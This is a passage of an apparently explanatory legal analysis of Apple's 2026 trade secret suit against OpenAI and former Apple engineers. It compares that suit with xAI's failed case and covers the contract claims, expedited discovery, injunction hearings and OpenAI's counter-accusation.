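- The paragraphs implied that the five would inevitably use xAI's secrets, a theory California courts reject. OpenAI cited *UCAR Technology v. Yan Li* (2017), in which Judge Davila had struck allegations that former employees could not help using their old employer's secrets at a competing company.
- The five had no important connection to what Li and Fraiture allegedly did.
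- xAI had damaged the reputations of innocent people in a highly publicized lawsuit.
- Removing the paragraphs would spare OpenAI the cost of discovery about five more people.

The argument about reputation is the most sympathetic, because xAI had publicly linked five people to a "scheme" without saying what any of them did wrong. They weren't defendants, so they had no chance to answer in court.

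The claim that the five were irrelevant is less convincing. xAI alleged a coordinated hiring campaign, and the number of people hired is some evidence of one, even if it isn't evidence of theft. OpenAI also cited *Whittlestone v. Handi-Craft* (2010) on the value of avoiding needless expense, but the holding doesn't help it much. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a judge can't use Rule 12(f) to strike a damages request on the ground that the law doesn't allow those damages, because that argument belongs in a motion to dismiss. OpenAI's first reason has a similar problem, since it is really an argument that the allegations don't support a claim.

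Judge Lin never ruled on this request, because xAI replaced its complaint. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made a similar request against Apple. 9to5Mac's list of the arguments in OpenAI's August 26 reply contains no request to strike. OpenAI also had less reason to make one, because Apple accuses Peng, the only former employee it names besides the defendants, of more than changing jobs.

### Apple's contract claims

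Apple accuses Liu and Tan of breaching the Intellectual Property Agreement that each signed as a condition of employment. Apple alleges that the agreement forbids them to use or disclose its "Proprietary Information" without written consent, even after they leave, and requires them to return its property and documents. The wording Apple quotes from Tan's agreement differs slightly from Liu's and mentions "magnetic or optical media", probably because Tan joined Apple much earlier.

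Proprietary Information covers far more than trade secrets. In a separate suit against another engineer, Di Liu, Apple (2025) quoted a definition that includes trade secrets, reports, manuals, designs, prototypes and "any other materials or information relating to past, existing, and future products". Chang Liu and Tan may have signed other versions of the agreement, but a similar definition would let Apple avoid most of the dispute over whether it has identified a trade secret.

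The table compares what Apple needs for each kind of claim, assuming a similar definition applies.

| Alleged act | Trade secret claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liu kept an Apple laptop | It held a trade secret that he misappropriated | He did not return it |
| Liu downloaded the circuit-board presentation | The presentation contains a trade secret | He had no permission to take it, or he used or disclosed what it contains |
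| Tan asked about an unannounced product by its code name | He obtained, used or disclosed a trade secret | He used Proprietary Information in asking |
| Tan had Apple's exit checklist | The checklist is a trade secret, and he acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully | He took it when he left, or later used or disclosed it |

An employee who promises to return a laptop and keeps it has broken the promise even if the laptop is empty. A contract claim can therefore survive where a trade secret claim fails, as the contract claim against Pinot did in *Rivos*.

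Apple's contract claims still have weak points. Apple lists "soliciting and receiving" information among Liu's breaches, but the terms it quotes forbid only using, disclosing and taking information. Apple would have to argue that Liu, by encouraging Peng's updates, was "permitting" someone else to disclose information, which the agreement prohibits. Liu and Tan could also object that the agreement defines confidential information too broadly. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms that effectively barred a man from working in his field. Apple's agreement might face the same objection if Apple used it to stop engineers from applying their general skills, but a ban on keeping a laptop or downloading files doesn't prevent them from working in their field.

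OpenAI published Liu's messages with old colleagues, which could help him on part of the contract claim. Apple could hardly object to him disclosing its information to its own manager, who had asked for it in writing. But the messages don't help him with the allegations about the laptop or the downloads.

Apple's fallback position is that information falling short of a trade secret is still confidential under its agreements. This argument helps mainly against Liu and Tan, because they signed such an agreement and OpenAI did not.

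Apple could have accused OpenAI of inducing the two men to break their agreements, but that is a tort claim rather than a contract claim, and OpenAI would surely have answered it with the supersession argument it used against xAI. Apple's lawyers may or may not have had the February order in mind when they sued nearly five months later, but they left out the kinds of state-law claims that had failed for xAI.

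xAI's contract claim against Li was part of its separate suit against him, and it had no employment agreement with OpenAI to enforce.

### OpenAI's jurisdiction argument

OpenAI and its co-defendants argue that if Judge Davila dismisses the DTSA claims, he should also decline to hear Apple's contract claims, according to iClarified. This is their main reported argument against the contract claims.

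Apple's contract claims are in federal court only through supplemental jurisdiction, which lets a federal judge decide state-law claims that arise from the same events as a federal one. Federal courts can also hear large contract disputes between citizens of different states, but Apple is a California company and alleges that both men live in California. Under section 1367(c) of title 28 of the United States Code, the judge may decline to keep the contract claims after dismissing every claim that gave the court jurisdiction. The Supreme Court observed in *Carnegie-Mellon University v. Cohill* (1988) that when the federal claims are eliminated early, the usual considerations favor letting a state court decide the rest.

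This argument is sound, but section 1367(c) gives Judge Davila this reason to decline the contract claims only if all four of Apple's DTSA claims fail. Apple brings one each against Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io.

If the judge declined jurisdiction, OpenAI would also get less than the dismissal with prejudice it wants. The judge wouldn't have decided whether anyone broke a contract, so Apple could file the same claims in state court. The agreement provides for lawsuits in Santa Clara County, and federal law generally gives a plaintiff at least 30 days to refile, even if the deadline for suing has passed in the meantime.

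In their August 26 reply, the defendants said Apple's opposition did not address this argument. 9to5Mac and MacRumors don't mention an answer in their accounts of the opposition either. Judges sometimes treat silence as a concession, so Apple took a small risk. But Judge Davila will decide whether to do so here, and Apple may have thought the point not worth much space if it expected at least one DTSA claim to survive.

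OpenAI's general argument that Apple has not alleged any injury could also affect the contract claims, because a breach claim normally requires damage. Apple says only that it "has been damaged" by Liu's breach, without giving supporting facts. But California law allows nominal damages, a token sum for a breach that caused no measurable loss.

### If only the contract claims survive

Judge Davila could dismiss the DTSA claims against OpenAI and io but keep a claim under that act against Liu or Tan. The contract claims would then stay in his court, and Apple could still subpoena documents from OpenAI, whose files would hold most of what Apple wants to know about Liu's work.

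The contract claims are worth less to Apple than the trade secret claims. California doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract, while the DTSA lets a court add up to twice the ordinary award for willful and malicious misappropriation. Apple would also collect contract damages from two individuals instead of from OpenAI, which Apple says was worth $852 billion in April 2026.

The claim against Liu is also limited because, as Apple discloses in a footnote, his employment contract sends disputes to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, with an exception for preliminary injunctions. Apple therefore requests only preliminary relief in its contract claim against him, while in the claim against Tan it also seeks damages and possibly a permanent injunction. An arbitrator may decide whether Liu broke his agreement. Liu could lose his right to arbitrate by litigating too long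 in court, since the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022) that the other side need not show the delay harmed it.

OpenAI may soon have to choose among these kinds of claims itself. On October 14, 2026, it told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. It asked for time to investigate possible counterclaims (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). If OpenAI brings counterclaims for interference or unfair competition over those files, Apple can respond with the supersession argument that OpenAI made against xAI.

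## Discovery and injunction rulings in Apple's case

While OpenAI's August 2026 motion to dismiss was pending, Judge Davila ordered the company to give Apple some evidence early and said he would probably grant Apple a preliminary injunction. Neither step decides the motion, because each has its own legal test. As of December 2, 2026, neither a ruling on the motion nor a signed injunction had been reported.

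### Three different tests

Apple needs only plausible allegations to survive a motion to dismiss, but it must show good cause to get discovery ahead of the normal schedule. Under the federal rules, both sides usually have to wait until they have met to plan discovery, though a judge can let one side start sooner. Judges in Northern California often follow *Semitool v. Tokyo Electron* (2002), a patent case in which the judge asked whether the need for early discovery outweighed the harm to the party providing it. They consider how much discovery the plaintiff wants, why it can't wait, and whether the plaintiff has a pending request for an injunction.

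A preliminary injunction is harder to get, since it restrains a defendant who hasn't lost the case. The Supreme Court set the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the Ninth Circuit allowed "serious questions" about the merits to replace likely success when the hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiff. Irreparable harm is harm that money can't fix later, and losing a trade secret often qualifies because a court can't make a competitor forget what it has learned.

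The judge also looks at different material for each request.

| Request | What the party making it must show | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The complaint states no plausible claim | The complaint, with its facts assumed true |
| Expedited discovery | Good cause | Each side's reasons, including sworn statements |
| Preliminary injunction | Likely success (or serious questions) and likely irreparable harm, plus the other two factors | Evidence from both sides, with relaxed rules about its form |

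Suppose Northgate's complaint alleges only that Ruiz took the coating recipe and that Halden hired her. Northgate then finds a photograph of the recipe taped to one of Halden's ovens. The photograph would be excellent evidence for an injunction, but the complaint would remain deficient until Northgate amended it.

### Apple's requests in August

On August 3, Apple asked for an injunction barring Liu, Tan and OpenAI from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Apple also requested expedited discovery that month.

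OpenAI opposed the injunction on August 31. It called the allegations a "witch hunt" and the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making", as Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reported. The same day, Apple told the court that OpenAI was destroying evidence.

Apple also described what it had found on a laptop Liu had used. According to Engadget's *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*, Apple said Liu had used one of its circuit schematics to run simulations in his work for OpenAI and had mentioned tools with the same names as Apple's internal engineering tools.

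The simulations may be the most important new fact in the case. Apple alleged in its complaint that Liu downloaded files, but it identified no work at OpenAI in which he used them. If the new account is right, he used a particular file for a particular task at OpenAI, which would support both misappropriation by Liu and vicarious liability for OpenAI. The tool names are weaker evidence, because an engineer might give a new program a familiar name without copying anything from the old one.

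### The October 13 order

Judge Davila granted part of Apple's request for expedited discovery on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the order. The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five days for anything they had already collected for the lawsuit. Apple was to receive:

- Forensic images that the defendants had already made. A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage, including traces of deleted files.
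- Documents that OpenAI used to interview Apple candidates for its consumer hardware group, such as checklists, scripts and guides, along with technical presentations that summarize the interviews or refer to Apple's technology or parts.
- All of Liu's conversations with Peng on LINE since January 1, 2026.

Apple could also question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath within 30 days of receiving everything, and could seek testimony from representatives of the corporate defendants. The judge refused a fourth individual deposition for now.

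These categories match gaps in Apple's complaint fairly closely. Apple had found only some of Liu and Peng's messages, and it alleged that he had asked her to move their conversation to LINE. The interview documents could show whether OpenAI wanted candidates to bring parts from products already on sale or something more sensitive.

Judge Davila refused to order early production of all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware. He thought such requests were better handled in ordinary discovery. The ruling was a setback for Apple because its best allegation against OpenAI itself is based on the metal-finishing process. But he objected to the request's breadth and timing and did not find the allegation weak.

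He postponed ruling on every request that used the term "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined". A literal reading of the phrase could include a published iPhone manual. Apple had five days to consult the defendants and propose a narrower definition.

The judge also called OpenAI's argument that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous" and agreed that responding would be burdensome. But he said OpenAI was ignoring the preliminary list of trade secrets that Apple had already given the defendants. That list makes it harder for OpenAI to say it doesn't know what Apple is accusing it of taking. But the list isn't part of the complaint, so it doesn't rebut OpenAI's argument that the complaint is too vague.

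Two weeks later, on October 28, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to give Apple further details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. The granted requests may include narrower versions of those Judge Davila had postponed.

### The experts' dispute over Liu's devices

Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade secret file in March 2026, Bot Mutiny reported. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file "in connection with any AI platform".

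Both experts could be right, because an engineer can open a schematic in an ordinary circuit simulator without giving it to an AI system. The defense expert's finding, as reported, therefore leaves much of Apple's accusation unanswered. *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that Apple separately accuses Liu of running its circuit designs in LTspice, a common simulation program, and then training an AI agent to run simulations using Apple's engineering logic. Apple argued that the agent made Apple's secrets more likely to spread through OpenAI's systems. The defense expert's finding contradicts the allegation about the agent if the agent ran on what the expert considered an AI platform.

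The other dispute is over whether Liu and Peng destroyed evidence. In June 2026, Liu allegedly told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then use them more. Apple says Liu knew by then that it was investigating him. Restoring a computer usually erases it, and further use can overwrite what remains. According to Qureshi, Peng agreed to wipe the devices, and Apple considers the messages proof that the two destroyed evidence. The defendants replied that Apple had not argued that either Liu or Peng actually deleted or restored anything.

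Judge Davila declined to decide which expert was right. For expedited discovery, he needed only a reason to act quickly, and he found Apple's concern about losing logs and other data "well-taken". If someone was told to wipe a device, that is a good reason to copy it soon, even if nobody followed the instruction.

### The October 14 hearing

The next day, Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees now at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, Claims Journal reported. It would be his first substantive ruling in the dispute.

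He was less receptive to Apple's request for a forensic inspection of every device and repository containing its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, responded by narrowing the request to a small number of employees, saying that OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400.

This retreat was sensible because Apple has accused only a small fraction of its former employees at OpenAI of taking anything. Searching the whole hardware group would also expose OpenAI's plans for unreleased products to a competitor, even if only outside experts saw the files.

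The motion to dismiss was originally due for argument on October 1, according to MacRumors. It was still pending when the judge made these remarks.

### OpenAI's promise

In response, OpenAI volunteered not to use the disputed information while the case continues, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, Levytam reported. Liu, Tan, Peng and the 11 other employees Apple mentioned in August also total 14, but that may be a coincidence. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) also reported on October 23 that the defendants had agreed to a forensic inspection.

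OpenAI's promise not to use the information is poor evidence that it has the information, although AppleInsider's headline described it as secrets that OpenAI "seemingly admits it has". A company can promise not to use something it denies having, and OpenAI has good reason to do so when a judge is about to order the same thing. The promise is also consistent with OpenAI's denials that it needs Apple's secrets.

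The promise may still have made an injunction less urgent. Judge Davila could accept it and decide that Apple no longer faces immediate harm, or he could make it a court order if the parties agree. An order would protect Apple better because a judge can punish a violation as contempt. Judges are also cautious about promises a party makes only after learning it is likely to lose, since the party might later change its mind.

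Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without simply referring to another document. OpenAI could fairly object to an order barring it from using "Apple Originated Information", for the reason Judge Davila gave when he postponed those discovery requests.

### OpenAI's accusation against Apple

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee of taking its secrets to Apple. The employee had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple. OpenAI said the employee had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" to personal accounts, including images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI also said the employee had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives.

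OpenAI implied that the information had influenced HomeView, Apple's smart display, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI cries foul, says Apple stole secrets from it in 2026* (2026). OpenAI wanted time to investigate before deciding on counterclaims.

Apple replied that it has policies against using a former employer's confidential information and had found nothing to support the accusation. It said OpenAI was trying to distract from "significant evidence" against OpenAI's own employees.

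Sending files to personal accounts before changing jobs is close to what Li and Fraiture allegedly did in the xAI case, where OpenAI argued successfully that it was not responsible for their conduct. The alleged presentation to Apple executives is more serious because it would mean that Apple received the information, but OpenAI would still have to allege that the executives had reason to know it was secret. The suggestion about HomeView also needs more support, since two companies can design similar home devices independently.

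OpenAI's accusation is no defense to Apple's claims. Two companies can misappropriate each other's secrets, and each can sue.

### The case by early December

OpenAI appears to have countersued Apple, since Qureshi's article links to a November 27 iPhone in Canada story about OpenAI countersuing over AI hardware trade secrets. A countersuit might mean that Judge Davila had already denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss, because a defendant normally brings counterclaims in its answer, which it doesn't have to file while such a motion is pending. But OpenAI could also have answered without waiting for a ruling, as it did in xAI's case, where it filed an answer and a motion to dismiss on the same day.

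Apple has also expanded its list of secrets from 104 to 481. *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (Dent, 2026) reported the new total on December 1, and Qureshi reported the earlier one. The increase doesn't necessarily make Apple's case proportionally stronger, because a company can divide one long engineering document into many secrets. But a numbered list should give OpenAI a much clearer idea of what Apple claims than the five categories in the July complaint did.

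Whether the list affects the motion depends on where Apple put it. Qureshi's headline calls the suit "amended", but the article refers only to a series of court filings, and Dent's headline calls the document a court filing. If Apple did file an amended complaint, it replaced the one OpenAI challenged in August, and OpenAI would have to file a new motion, as it did after xAI amended in October 2025. Apple would have needed OpenAI's consent or the judge's permission to amend, since its right to do so without either expired on August 26. If the list is only a discovery document, it doesn't change the complaint.

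AppleInsider described the July 2027 date as part of a trial schedule, while Qureshi wrote that proceedings will continue through 2027. The schedule does not resolve the motion to dismiss.

### What these events suggest about the motion

Judge Davila's "highly likely" remark was a bad sign for OpenAI's motion, because a judge who thinks Apple will probably win a trade secret claim is unlikely to find the same claim implausible. Such remarks are tentative but can be reliable. Judge Lin told xAI in January that she was inclined to rule against it, and she did so in February.

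The inference has limits, though, because Apple supported its injunction request with evidence about Liu's laptop that isn't in the July complaint. In *Rivos*, Judge Davila refused to consider an engineer's damaging admission because Apple had left it out of its complaint. He could find the laptop evidence convincing and still dismiss some claims as inadequately pleaded, while letting Apple add the evidence in an amended complaint.

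An injunction might also be weak evidence for Apple's claims against OpenAI itself. Judge Davila spoke of restraining former Apple employees, which he could do based on the claims against Liu and Tan. Under Rule 65, such an order would also bind anyone, including their colleagues, who knew about it and actively helped them violate it. The order could even be based on the employment agreements, without a finding that anyone misappropriated a trade secret. xAI won a restraining order against Li in a separate suit, but OpenAI still got xAI's case against it dismissed.

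If OpenAI really has no use for Apple's secrets, an order not to use them would do it little harm, so Apple might need to raise only serious questions about the merits to get one. But a claim that raises serious questions should normally be plausible too. If the parties agreed to an injunction, it would imply almost nothing about the merits, because Judge Davila would not have had to decide whether Apple was likely to win.

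The October 13 order is weaker evidence than the remark. Judge Davila did not decide whether Apple's allegations were true, and his finding of good cause depended heavily on the risk of losing data. Still, judges sometimes halt discovery when a motion to dismiss seems likely to end a case, and he allowed Apple to go ahead with discovery.

Together, these events make dismissal of the whole suit unlikely, and dismissal with prejudice even less likely. Apple's claim against Liu looks the most likely to survive. The events are much weaker evidence about io, which Apple has not clearly connected to Liu's files.

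### Why xAI got no similar help

xAI had also wanted more evidence from inside OpenAI, but Judge Lin refused in March, and again in June, to give it six more months to look.

Timing was part of the difference. Apple asked for early discovery within two months of suing, when its complaint had not been dismissed and its request for an injunction was pending. xAI had no live claim against OpenAI when it first asked for its pause, just after the February dismissal. The Supreme Court said in *Iqbal* that a plaintiff with an inadequate complaint isn't entitled to discovery, so a plaintiff who has just lost a motion to dismiss is in a weak position to ask for time to look for evidence.

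Apple also gave its judge more reason to act. It had Liu's laptop, an expert who had examined it, and messages about wiping other devices. xAI had no comparable evidence connecting OpenAI to Li's copying and hoped to find some in another six months.

In October, OpenAI asked for time to investigate Apple. Like xAI when it asked for more time, OpenAI suspected a competitor before it knew what the competitor had done with its files. But OpenAI had not yet brought a claim, whereas xAI wanted to revive one that Judge Lin had already dismissed.
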